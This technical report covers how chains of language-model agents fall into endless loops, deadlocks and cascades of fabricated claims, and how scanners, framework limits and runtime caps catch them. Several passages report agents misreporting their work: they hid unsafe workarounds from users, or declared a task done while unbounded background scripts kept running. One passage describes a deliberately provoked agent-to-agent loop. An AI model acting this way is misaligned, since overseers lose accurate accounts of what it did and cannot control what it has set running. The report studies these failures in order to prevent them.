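# Endless loops, deadlocks and fabricated facts in chains of language-model agents

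## How agents are chained and the three ways a chain fails

A chain of language-model agents is a software system in which several programs, each built around a large language model, pass work to one another until a task is done. Companies build such chains to process invoices, route customer complaints and draft contracts. A chain can fail even when every agent in it keeps running. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Agents may call tools or each other endlessly, wait for each other so that none can proceed, or pass on as fact a statement that one of them made up.

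### What an agent is

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open a database or send a payment. An *agent* is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can call tools, read the results and choose the next step. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, similarly defines agents as language models using tools in a loop.

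OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent software, describes the loop. The program sends input to the model, and the model replies. If the reply is a final answer, the loop ends. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a search of a supplier database, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the message history and calls the model again. If the reply passes the job to another agent, the program switches to that agent and starts the loop again. The message history serves as the agent's memory of the job. It grows with every turn, and anything added to it, true or false, can affect every later step.

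This cycle usually ends when the model replies. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the spending. In Anthropic's agent software, for example, these caps are optional, and without them the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own.

### Hand-offs and arrangements

A *chain* is any system in which one agent's output becomes another's input, whether the agents are arranged in a line, a tree or a cycle. A *hand-off* is the point at which one agent passes a message, a task or control to another. Software vendors often use "hand-off" more narrowly. In Microsoft's agent framework (Microsoft, 2026), an agent hands off by calling a special tool, and control moves to the target agent. The wider sense is more useful for finding faults, because a false statement can pass between agents in an ordinary message as easily as in a transfer of control. The *orchestrator* is the program or agent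 that decides which agent runs next and when the work is finished.

The simplest way to chain agents is in a line, with the order fixed in code. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, gives the example of a law firm where one agent picks a contract template, the next adapts the clauses, another checks them against regulations and the last rates the risk. Microsoft advises against a line if early stages may produce bad output and there is no reasonable way to stop later stages from building on it.

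Agents can also work at the same time on the same input. For example, four agents might assess a company's shares from different angles, and a program would merge their findings. Agents working in parallel cannot reliably coordinate changes to a shared record, and they may return contradictory results with no rule for resolving them.

In a group chat, all agents write into one thread and a chat manager picks which agent replies next. A common version pairs a maker, which proposes something, with a checker, which criticises it and sends it back. Microsoft suggests limiting group chats to three agents or fewer, because endless exchanges are harder to prevent in larger groups. It also warns against using group chats when the manager has no objective way to tell that the task is complete.

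In some chains, the agents decide where each task goes next. At a telephone company, a triage agent might answer easy questions, pass billing disputes to one specialist and pass network faults to another. Either specialist might then pass the customer on again. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* warns of the typical fault, in which agents repeatedly pass along tasks they cannot handle.

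A manager agent with helpers suits jobs that nobody can plan in advance. The manager splits the job, assigns the pieces, collects the results and revises the plan. Reid and colleagues point out that the manager's weaknesses spread to all the agents below it, because the helpers generally do not see the whole task and so have little basis for questioning a bad instruction. They also describe a looser setting with no manager, where each department runs its own long-lived agent and the agents interact only when they share resources or their work overlaps. Many real systems mix several of these arrangements.

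A company might pay its suppliers through four agents. The intake agent reads each invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The vendor agent checks these details against the supplier's record, the approval agent decides whether to pay, and the payment agent sends the money. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the agents in that order, except that the approval agent may return an invoice to the vendor agent with a question, and the vendor agent may ask the intake agent to reread the invoice. The company handles many invoices at once, so several copies of each agent may be working on the same supplier records.

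### Loops, deadlocks and cascades

A *feedback path* is a route through code, tools and agents that can return to an earlier step and run it again. Every agent contains one, and most are harmless because they have an *effective bound*, a limit on turns, time or money that stops the path whatever the model outputs. An *endless loop* is a feedback path that keeps running costly steps because it has no effective bound. In the payables chain, the vendor agent queries a company register that is out of service, reads the error message and queries again. The program doesn't limit the attempts, so the agent keeps running up charges until somebody notices.

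*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed 68 such loops in public agent code, defines them the same way. A loop with a visible exit can still count as endless if the exit depends on what the model returns. "Endless" therefore describes what the code permits, and the same loop may stop after two turns in some runs.

A *deadlock* is a state in which each agent in a group waits for something that only another member of the group can provide. The term comes from operating systems, where programs can block each other over files and devices. In the payables chain, the vendor agent has locked a supplier's record and will not release it until the approval agent answers a question about the invoice. The approval agent has to read that record before it can answer, so both wait.

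In a *livelock*, as in a deadlock, the task makes no progress, but the agents keep responding to each other. For example, the approval agent returns a supplier summary as too long, and the vendor agent shortens it by cutting the bank details. The approval agent then returns it as incomplete, and the vendor agent restores the details, which makes the summary too long again.

Livelocks and endless loops often occur together, but they are different faults. A missing bound is visible in the source code, but detecting a lack of progress can require interpreting the messages, so Hou and colleagues leave purely semantic lack of progress out of their search. A cap of fifty turns would end the dispute over the supplier summary, but only after fifty useless turns, and the invoice would still be unpaid.

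A *fabricated claim*, commonly called a hallucination, is a statement that a model produces without support in its sources. A *cascade* occurs when later agents reuse such a claim, build on it or act on it. In the payables chain, the vendor agent finds nothing on file about a supplier's new bank account, yet writes that the supplier has confirmed the account. The approval agent treats this statement as the result of a check, and the payment agent sends money to an account that nobody verified.

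Reid and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an invented factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent reorganises the factory around the order, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. They argue that the receiving agent typically accepts the earlier output as valid, whereas a human colleague might have questioned a tenfold jump.

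A claim can also become false when one agent passes it to the next. In another of their examples, an agent that manages a power grid correctly reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent that writes public announcements then says that power is back, and residents overload the substation by switching everything on. A check on the first agent's output alone would not have caught the error. False claims do not always cascade, because later agents can also remove errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that they did so on average in chains of three.

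### What an operator sees

An endless loop looks like normal work because model calls succeed and the log keeps filling up. The bill rises, often faster with each turn because the program sends the model an ever longer history, but it can also stay small. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers deliberately started a conversation between two agents on the chat service Discord that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. That is fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, which an alarm for runaway spending could easily miss. The messages would also have looked like legitimate work, since the agents had drifted into designing a protocol for coordinating with each other.

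Frequent messages between agents can also look like a loop when there isn't one. The researchers thought of this test after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, took it for an infinite loop and shut one down. A user had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

In a deadlock, the status page shows each agent with an open task, and invoices enter the chain but none leaves. Unless the agents keep polling for an answer, the model bill for those invoices stops growing, so a cost report looks better than usual. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), a catalogue of such faults, notes that stalled or repeating workflows have no failure signal of their own, so people tend to notice them only indirectly, through timeouts or unexplained deadlocks. In a livelock, the agents keep exchanging messages, as in a loop, but produce no output, as in a deadlock. The count of finished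 invoices is a better way to detect both deadlocks and livelocks than any measure of activity.

A cascade looks like a normal success when it ends. The invoice is marked "paid", every agent has completed its step, and the log contains a reason for each decision. Someone can find the fault only by comparing the result with something outside the chain, such as the supplier's confirmation.

An agent can also report success while a loop it started is still running. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, a user asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch the file for staleness. The agent started two background scripts, neither of which had a stopping condition. It then announced that the setup was complete, while the scripts kept running on the owner's server.

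### Why ordinary error handling misses them

Conventional software reports failures as errors that the surrounding program can catch. A missing file produces an error code and a slow service triggers a timeout, and the program then retries, logs the error or stops. The failures described here may produce no error. Each model call in a loop returns a valid reply. An agent in a deadlock is in a legitimate state, waiting for an answer. The invented bank confirmation is a well-formed sentence in the right field, so it passes a format check.

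Agents often don't pass on even genuine errors. When the company register is down, the program typically writes the error message into the history as more text for the model to respond to. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated faults such as missing files and unreachable web pages. The agents frequently resorted to unsafe workarounds, and in half of those cases they did not report the unsafe behaviour to the user. Retry code can add to the problem because catching a failure and sending the same request again is itself a feedback path.

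In a conventional program, a developer writes the condition that ends a loop, but in an agent the model's output often determines whether the work is finished. That output often also determines whether the next model relies on a claim, because the next model may have only the wording of the message to judge by. Wording is a poor guide to accuracy, and relying on it gives the component most likely to be wrong a large influence over whether its output is checked. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, models rarely express uncertainty and often present wrong statements with authority, which leads later components and people to skip verification.

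### Accident and provocation

All of these failures can happen without anyone trying to cause them. Jha and colleagues call a failure accidental when an agent does harm after a harmless fault in its surroundings and no adversary is present. A failure is provoked when an outsider supplies the input that sets it off. The outsider needs no access to the code. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only use the agent in the normal way, by sending it requests, documents or links that keep it retrying. Someone who did not own the two agents provoked the nine-day conversation by telling each of them to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. Provocation does not always succeed. In the same study, a user asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and the agent waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.

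Accidental failures and attacks depend on the same weaknesses. The vendor agent will keep querying a page that doesn't respond, whether the register has broken down or a fraudster has put a dead link on the invoice. A model can invent a false bank confirmation, or somebody can plant one in the document, and the approval agent passes it on in either case if nothing compares it with the supplier's record. Limiting the queries and checking the confirmation help against both accidents and attacks. An attacker who has found an input that causes a failure can send it again, and can choose the invoice with the largest sum, whereas an accident happens only when such an input turns up by chance. From here on, this report deals mainly with accidental failures.

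## Finding unbounded loops before the system runs

The code and its settings determine whether a feedback path has an effective bound, so a reviewer can check for one before the chain handles its first invoice. Test runs are less reliable, because a loop that stops quickly in every test may run for days when the company register fails. The reviewer lists the feedback paths and, for each one, finds out what keeps it going, what each round costs and whether a limit covers that path.

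### Reviewing the code by hand

Some feedback paths are easy to spot, such as a `while` loop or a function that calls itself. Others don't appear as loops in the program text. For example, retry code resends a failed request, and a tool can start another agent that calls the same tool. Many developers also use a *framework*, a library that supplies the agent's loop and the hand-offs. In a framework, one line connecting agent A to agent B and another connecting B to A are enough to form a cycle.

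In the payables chain, each of the four agents has its own cycle of model and tool calls. The approval agent can also return an invoice to the vendor agent, the vendor agent can return one to the intake agent, and the code that queries the company register may retry after an error. The chain therefore has seven feedback paths, even though it looks almost linear.

For each path, the reviewer looks for the condition that starts another round. A path controlled by a fixed counter always ends, but one that depends on a model's reply, a tool's result, an exception or the state of an outside system may continue indefinitely. Some paths depend on several of these. The approval agent and the vendor agent keep exchanging messages as long as the approval agent has another question, and the register queries repeat as long as the register returns errors. Both paths can end on their own, but only a counter,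 a clock or a budget guarantees that they will.

The reviewer also notes what resources each iteration uses and what lasting changes it makes. A loop that reads a file line by line stops at the end of the file and uses almost no resources, so it needs no further attention. The reviewer looks more closely at loops that call a model, start an agent or open a support ticket, and at loops that add to the message history, which may outgrow the model's context window.

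What remains is to check the limits, and a limit somewhere near the loop isn't enough. Suppose the orchestrator contains these lines:

```
while verdict != "approved":
    report = run(vendor_agent, invoice, max_turns=10)
    verdict = run(approval_agent, report, max_turns=10)
```

The setting `max_turns=10` stops each agent after ten turns, but nothing counts the rounds of the outer loop. If the approval agent rejects every report, the vendor agent may have taken 1,000 turns after 100 rounds without exceeding its limit. A bound is effective only when it constrains the repeated path itself. Hou and colleagues call this property *bound coverage*, and the outer loop lacks it. An orchestrator would have it if it allowed three rounds and then sent the invoice to a person.

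A limit may also be declared but never enforced. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found six such limits in their own work, all declared in a readable place. A reviewer should therefore trace each limit from the settings file to the line of code that stops the loop.

Even enforced limits can fail if the program resets them. Bhardwaj and colleagues analyse chains in which a failure at a late step can send work back to an agent that had already finished. The program then restores that agent's budget of attempts so that it can redo the work. If every agent has its own repair budget, two agents can keep sending work back to each other without either counter running out. A single repair budget for the whole chain, which is never restored, prevents this. The number of remaining attempts can then rise only when the number of remaining repairs falls, so the process has to end.

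The worst case is also easy to calculate in advance. If the whole chain is allowed *R* repairs and each agent is allowed *m* attempts, the total number of attempts cannot exceed (*R* + 1) times the sum of every agent's *m*. Four agents with three attempts each and two repairs between them can make at most (2 + 1) × (4 × 3) = 36 attempts. One attempt may contain many model calls, so the number of calls per attempt also needs a limit.

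### Checking the shape of the workflow

Programs can do part of this review. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a workflow from the code as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each permitted move. One check starts at the exits and follows the arrows backwards, marking every node it reaches. A workflow that enters an unmarked node can never finish. The work grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and the program checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second.

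This check would catch the fault shown in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a troubleshooting page for its LangGraph framework. In that example, node A leads only to node B, and B leads only back to A. But the payables chain would pass the check, because the approval agent can always send an invoice on to payment. The check requires only that an exit exists, even if a model's reply alone decides whether the chain takes it.

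Xavier and colleagues found structural defects such as dead ends and unreachable exits in 27% of 18 workflows. They had built the workflows to test the program, and they warn against reading the figure as a rate for systems in use. The method also needs an explicit graph, which many projects don't have. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Wei in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects still used some form of unstructured loop.

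### How IAL-Scan works

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program named after their term "infinite agentic loops", to find loops that lack a bound. It reads source code without running it and follows much the same steps as a human reviewer.

IAL-Scan first translates the code into a common form, because frameworks express the same behaviour differently. For example, one project starts an agent with `Runner.run()` and another with `AgentExecutor.invoke()`. IAL-Scan parses the Python files and records which parts can run, what controls their repetition, where they call models or tools, what stored data they change, and which limits and exits they contain. Its rules cover eight frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI, Google ADK, LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Semantic Kernel and the OpenAI Agents SDK. These rules let it record a branching connection in LangGraph as a routing decision, or a delegated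 task in CrewAI as an agent run, although the source code contains no direct call. If it cannot determine which agent or tool a call will reach, it marks the target as unresolved.

IAL-Scan builds a *dependence graph* from these records. The nodes are mainly controllers, costly calls and changes to growing data, and the arrows show how execution can move between them. Ordinary loops, functions that call themselves, agents that restart and retries after an exception all produce arrows back to an earlier node.

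IAL-Scan then searches the graph for *strongly connected components*, which are groups of nodes, each as large as possible, in which every node can reach every other by following the arrows. Any cycle lies inside one such group, so the search finds all the places where execution could repeat. In a simple graph of the payables chain, the intake, vendor and approval agents form one component because work can travel from any of them to any other. The payment agent is outside it because it never returns an invoice. A single node counts as a candidate only if it has an arrow to itself.

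After finding a component, a reviewer still has to check each cycle in it. The component in the payables example contains two cycles, one between intake and vendor and one between vendor and approval. A limit on questions from the approval agent would leave the requests to reread an invoice unbounded.

IAL-Scan leaves exits and limits out of the graph during this search and considers them only afterwards. It first drops groups that the agent can never enter, groups that do nothing costly, and known harmless patterns such as paging through search results. For each remaining group, it identifies what controls the repetition and looks for a bound that covers it. The framework's default limit can count as a bound, but any limit that is weak, switched off or bypassed does not.

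A language model takes part only after this, and only to discard false alarms. It receives the relevant code, including the loop, its condition and any possible limits, and may propose a reason to drop the candidate, such as a firm limit or code used only in tests. IAL-Scan accepts the reason if the supplied code supports it and it doesn't contradict the earlier analysis. The model cannot add findings, but it can still discard a real one.

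### A loop hidden inside a model call

One of the confirmed loops is in bisheng, a public project, in a function that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. The function's outer `while` loop checks the *finish reason*, a field that indicates why the model's reply ended, and runs again whenever the value is "tool_calls", which means the reply includes a request to run a tool.

In each round, the function sends the message history to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a web search call, the function adds the reply and a tool message to the history, then starts another round. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no tool calls, but the function sets no maximum number of rounds and no timeout.

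The code contains a `break`, the Python command for leaving a loop, which runs when the model requests a tool other than web search. It leaves only the inner loop that goes through the list of requested tools, which a hurried reviewer could miss. The finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop calls the model again. If the other tool was first on the list, the function has added nothing to the history and sends the same messages as before.

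The loop is harder to bound from outside because the rest of the program treats the whole function as one model call. An agent with a limit of ten turns could get stuck in its first turn and never reach the limit, which is outside the loop and doesn't count its rounds. The cap in the earlier example was inside the loop that needed it, but it didn't count the repeated rounds either. A counter in the outer `while` loop or a timeout that can interrupt the function would fix the problem.

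### What the search found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python repositories containing about 33 million lines of code. They selected applications built with the eight frameworks and excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report independently. They confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the reports were correct.

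In all six false alarms, the feedback path was real but had a limit that IAL-Scan did not recognise. One project relied on a framework default of three iterations, and two others kept their step counters outside the loop body. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, so it helps to search the settings and calling code before reporting a missing bound.

Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 cases (25.0%). In LiteRAG, for example, a planner requests a plan from the model until the program can parse the reply and accept the result. The code silently discards parsing errors, so if the model keeps producing malformed plans, the planner keeps sending the same request. Another 16 cases (23.5%) were tool-call loops like the one in bisheng. In a variant found in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code handles an empty reply by adding an instruction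 to respond with real output and trying again, with no cap on the attempts.

Multi-agent conversations without a turn limit accounted for 14 cases (20.6%), workflow cycles for nine, and messages that re-enter the system for seven. The last five cases involved repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluator feedback. The unbounded approval loop above would belong to this last group.

LangGraph and AutoGen together accounted for 45 of the 68 loops. Both frameworks let developers create cycles through ordinary function calls, so searching for the word `while` isn't enough to find every loop. They aren't necessarily the riskiest frameworks, since a framework with more projects in the sample would produce more findings even if its users were equally careful.

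The 47 affected projects, which IAL-Scan detected and two people confirmed, are 0.7% of the repositories. The true share may be higher because IAL-Scan could have missed some loops. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers checked 239 more code locations flagged by two other methods and found seven more real loops. But they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates, so nobody checked the other 6,285 repositories for missed loops. The sample also contained no projects in other programming languages.

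The researchers inferred the damage from the code and did not observe it. They list exhausted budgets and blocked model services as possible impacts of 65 of the loops, and an overfull message history as a possible impact of 19. Some of the loops may never have run for more than a few rounds. A clean report from IAL-Scan also would not rule out a livelock that has a limit, such as the dispute over the supplier summary.

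### How much the parts of IAL-Scan contribute

The researchers also switched off parts of the program one at a time. Without the language model, all 340 candidates became reports, 272 of them false. Without the rules for the frameworks, the program produced 276 reports and found only 61 of the 68 loops. Without the requirement that a loop involve agent activity, the number of candidates rose to 1,453 and the model processed almost ten times as much text.

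Removing the bound check raised the number of candidates surprisingly little, from 340 to 365. The language model evidently handled much of the separation of bounded loops from unbounded ones, and it was the least stable part of the program. In three identical runs, the code analysis found the same 340 candidates each time, but after the model's filtering the reports covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. Removing the bound check also reduced the number to 60, which is within the variation between runs. Removing the framework rules added far too many false alarms for this variation to explain.

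The choice of filter model mattered even more. The default was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the program issued 136 reports but kept only 41 of the 68 loops, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it kept 47. A team checking one project may do better without the filter, because the 340 candidates came from 264 projects, and a person can easily read the one or two candidates in a typical project.

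For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to find the loops directly. As a coding agent with access to the whole repository, it found 50 of the 68 and issued 140 reports, but it ran out of time or failed with an error in 75 projects. It used about 142,000 tokens per project, compared with 4,200 for IAL-Scan. When the model received the files one at a time, it found 23 and issued 183 reports.

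This comparison favours IAL-Scan. The 68 loops are the ones IAL-Scan had reported, so it could only score 68 out of 68. The other two methods found the seven additional loops. The researchers also gave each method three minutes per project, and the file-by-file version received at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters of each. The results support using a dedicated program to scan thousands of repositories. They are less relevant to a team that can let a coding agent spend an hour on its own code.

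### Default limits in common frameworks

The only limit on a path may be a framework default that doesn't appear in the project's code. These defaults differ across frameworks in size, in what they count and in what happens when an agent reaches them.

| Framework | Default limit | When the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns per run | The run stops with an error, unless the developer has supplied a fallback answer |
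| LangGraph for JavaScript | 25 super-steps per run | The run stops with an error |
| CrewAI | 20 or 25 iterations, depending on the page of the documentation | The agent must give its best answer |

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, hand-offs within a run go through the same loop as tool calls, so the turn limit also stops two agents that keep handing a customer back and forth. OpenAI's release notes confirm the default of ten turns and describe a new option, `max_turns=None`, that removes the limit. The JavaScript version has an equivalent option, `maxTurns=null`. Reviewers can easily overlook that leaving the setting out keeps the default limit, while setting it to `None` or `null` removes it.

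A *super-step* in LangGraph is one round of the workflow, in which several nodes may run in parallel. The limit of 25, which comes from LangChain's JavaScript documentation, caps the number of rounds but not the number of agents running in each, so a workflow that sends 40 invoices to 40 copies of an agent has used only one super-step. For Python, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* mentions a default without giving the number, so a reviewer would have to look it up in the installed version. The page suggests a higher limit for complex workflows and uses 1,000 in its example. If the workflow contains an accidental cycle, a higher limit would only let it run longer and cost more before failing.

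CrewAI's *Agents* page gives the default iteration limit as 20, while its *Customize Agents* page gives 25, so it is safest to set the limit explicitly. CrewAI also has an optional planning stage before a task. If a developer turns it on and leaves the maximum number of planning attempts unset, the agent keeps trying until the model judges that it is ready. A reviewer shouldn't assume that the iteration limit covers these attempts. The separate time limit is also unset by default.

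Anthropic's agent software, where limits are optional, needs the same scrutiny. Microsoft's Agent Framework can limit tool-calling iterations, but Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this limit applies only within a single request. A program that keeps making new requests needs another limit.

An error at the limit stops the work visibly but may lose the results so far. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's user forum, nirgi reports that the program doesn't get the intermediate state back after the error. A user of OpenAI's software describes the same problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*. Both frameworks offer a way around this. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* explains that a LangGraph workflow can track how many steps remain and return its results before the steps run out. In OpenAI's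 software, a developer can supply a function that returns a prepared answer instead of the error.

CrewAI's approach avoids the error but has a different risk. If the vendor agent reaches its iteration limit before it has checked a bank account, it must still give its best answer, and the approval agent may mistake that answer for the result of a completed check. The message should at least include a flag showing that the vendor agent reached its limit.

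An error can also start a new loop. If the orchestrator catches it and runs the vendor agent again, the agent gets another ten turns. This retry creates a feedback path that the original limit doesn't cover, so the reviewer has to add it to the list and find a bound for it too.

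## Stopping loops while the system runs

Human reviewers and scanners such as IAL-Scan miss some feedback paths, and even a bounded path can run long enough to be expensive. The program around the agents must therefore enforce its own limits while the system runs, because the model may not follow a prompt instruction to stop after ten turns.

### Layers of limits

A *turn cap* ends an agent's run after a fixed number of model calls. It needs only a counter, and it stops a vendor agent that keeps querying a dead register. But a turn that sends 1,000 tokens counts the same as one that sends 100,000, and the count doesn't advance while the agent waits for a hung tool.

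A *wall-clock limit* stops a run when a tool hangs. The program sets a deadline when the invoice arrives, and it must be able to interrupt a call in progress, because a check between turns never runs if the turn doesn't end. A deadline would also have ended the nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos*. Deadlines are less effective at controlling cost when many agents work in parallel, since forty agents can spend a lot in five minutes.

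A *money budget* for the whole request gives each invoice a single spending limit, shared by every agent, helper and retry. Before each model call, the program reserves the most the call could cost, then releases the unused part afterwards. Without the reservation, it could approve forty parallel calls against the same remaining dollar. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a summary of one company's expensive loop, also recommends a daily limit for the whole system, with a warning at 80% and automatic suspension as spending approaches the limit.

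A *hop count* is a number attached to every message. When one message leads an agent to send another, the program gives the new message the old number plus one, and it doesn't deliver any message whose number is above the maximum. Internet routers use a similar counter to discard data caught in a loop. The hop count is most useful where no orchestrator oversees the whole conversation, for example when two departments run their own agents or a reply comes back into the system by e-mail. The program has to copy the number itself, because a model that rewrites the message may leave it out. A hop count limits how long a chain of messages can get, but not how many new messages each one can trigger. If every message leads to two more, ten hops allow 2,046 messages.

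Two further controls examine what the agents are doing. A *repetition detector* looks for repeated actions, and a *progress test* checks whether the task is closer to completion. Both can end a loop long before it reaches a fixed cap, but they can also be wrong, so they supplement the caps rather than replace them.

### What a long run costs

Each turn of an agent resends a fixed prefix of *s* tokens, containing the instructions and tool descriptions, along with the history so far. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, turn *k* sends *s* + (*k* − 1)*a* tokens. Over *n* turns, the total input is

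*ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

With a prefix of 2,000 tokens and 500 new tokens per turn, 20 turns use 40,000 + 95,000 = 135,000 input tokens. At 200 turns, the total is 400,000 + 9,950,000 = 10.35 million, about 77 times as many tokens for ten times as many turns. Output tokens add to the cost, but their number grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

Caching and trimming both reduce this bill. With *caching*, the provider charges less for the beginning of a request if it has recently processed the same text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that caches the stable part of its instructions, and puts the saving at about 88% of the input cost of the cached part. With *trimming*, the program shortens or removes old history before the next call. The table applies these measures to the example, counting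 each cached token as 0.12 of a full-price token.

| | 20 turns | 200 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching or trimming | 135,000 | 10.35 million | 77 |
| Prefix cached | 102,000 | 10.0 million | 98 |
| Prefix and history cached | 26,000 | 1.33 million | 51 |
| History trimmed to 10,000 tokens, no caching | 135,000 | 2.30 million | 17 |

Caching the prefix alone saves little in a long loop, because the prefix makes up less than 4% of the tokens sent over 200 turns. Caching the history as well cuts the bill for 200 turns by 87%, but the cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Trimming the history stops this growth, because each turn sends the same 12,000 tokens once the history reaches its limit. The two measures partly conflict, since the caching discount applies only while the start of the request stays the same, and trimming changes that part.

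OpenDev trims the conversation in stages. It logs a warning when the conversation fills 70% of the context window and replaces old tool results with short references at 80%. It prunes more aggressively at 85% and 90%, and at 99% a model summarises the conversation. The early stages often free enough space to make a summary unnecessary.

Trimming can also cause loops, because it may delete the record of what the agent has already done. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on CodeGym, a set of puzzles that agents solve through tool calls. They counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. With its full history, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. When a summary replaced older messages, the figure rose to 57.3%, and the average run grew from 12.2 to 15.0 steps. Three of Google's Gemini models also looped more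 often with summaries.

In a separate test, the researchers took 300 shortened histories and asked the model for its next action, with and without the record of its latest tool call. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and in 48.8% when it was missing. A program that trims the history should therefore keep recent calls. This won't stop every loop, since summaries that explicitly listed past actions still led to loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. The repetition detector also needs its own list of calls, stored where trimming can't delete it.

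### The eleven-day conversation

The most widely repeated story about the cost of such loops concerns GetOnStack, which used four agents to research market data. According to ZenML, one agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange continued for eleven days before anyone noticed. The system had no iteration limit or cost alert. The reported bill was $47,000 over four weeks.

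Spread over eleven days, $47,000 is about $178 an hour. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, that would buy 59 million tokens an hour, or one 100,000-token call every six seconds. Two agents taking turns would have difficulty keeping up that pace. A more expensive model or several conversations at once could explain the spending.

The weekly figures don't add up to the $47,000 total either. ZenML lists model charges of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658. If the loop ran until the end of the fourth week, it fell within the last two weeks, which cost $24,640 together, so it would have cost at most $93 an hour. Servers and other expenses might account for the remaining $21,342. However, *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, a newsletter that names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy, calls the whole sum an API bill.

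The figures come from the company itself, and ZenML points out that the account also promotes GetOnStack's infrastructure product, so they are weak evidence of what a loop typically costs. The fault is still believable, and it is simple to prevent. Charges rose sevenfold in the second week, so a weekly limit of $500 would have stopped the system before it had spent $1,000 in total.

### How nested limits multiply

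A chain can also run up a large bill without exceeding any of its limits. Suppose the orchestrator allows 10 rounds of questions about an invoice, each round runs 3 agents, each agent may take 25 turns, and the orchestrator makes up to 3 attempts at each agent's run. One invoice can then lead to 10 × 3 × 25 × 3 = 2,250 model calls.

By the cost formula, a run of 25 turns sends 200,000 tokens, so the 90 permitted runs could send 18 million. The library that contacts the model may also try each failed request up to three times without developers noticing, which would raise the maximum from 2,250 requests to 6,750.

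If the whole invoice has a budget of 150 calls, the chain stops at 150, however the rounds and retries combine. The smaller limits are still useful because they stop one agent from using up the whole budget and show which agent got stuck.

### Detecting repeated calls

OpenDev computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a text, from the name and arguments of each tool call, so identical calls produce identical fingerprints. The program keeps the fingerprints of the last 20 calls. When the same fingerprint appears three times, the program adds a warning to the conversation and skips the tool calls for that turn.

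If the agent then makes the same call again, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. If the user agrees, the program allows one more call and then resumes detection. If the user refuses, the program gives the model new guidance and lets it continue. Bui argues that a model can ignore a warning but cannot bypass a pause in execution. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the warning and pauses at the third identical call.

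This rule misses long cycles. If an agent repeats a cycle of ten different calls, each call appears only twice in any window of 20, so the detector is never triggered. A single agent may rarely do this, but a chain can. For example, if the intake, vendor and approval agents share one window and each make four different calls per round, every round contains twelve different calls. Giving each agent its own window would catch the repetition.

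Small differences between calls can also hide a loop. Chen and colleagues normalise spacing and the order of arguments before comparing calls. An argument whose value changes, such as the current time, would still produce a new fingerprint on every call.

The opposite error is to stop an agent that has a good reason to repeat a call. The payment agent might ask the bank every minute whether a transfer has cleared, and OpenDev's rule would interrupt it at the third query. Chen and colleagues count a repeat only if the result is also identical, byte for byte, so a change from "pending" to "cleared" would not count as a loop. In their tests, 29.9% of the original model's repeated calls returned new information, so a rule based on calls alone would have counted many useful steps as repeats.

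The stricter rule mistakes two "pending" replies in a row for a loop, and it misses repeated error messages that include the time, because each copy differs. The program also has to run the tool before it can compare results, which is too late if the repeated call sends a payment. OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, tolerates short waits by reacting only when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. An agent that alternates between two calls would never trigger that rule.

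Detecting a loop also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do something more useful. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused exact repeats of earlier calls and returned the earlier result. It lowered the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. Prompting the model to reflect when it was stuck reduced the share of looping runs only to 55.3%.

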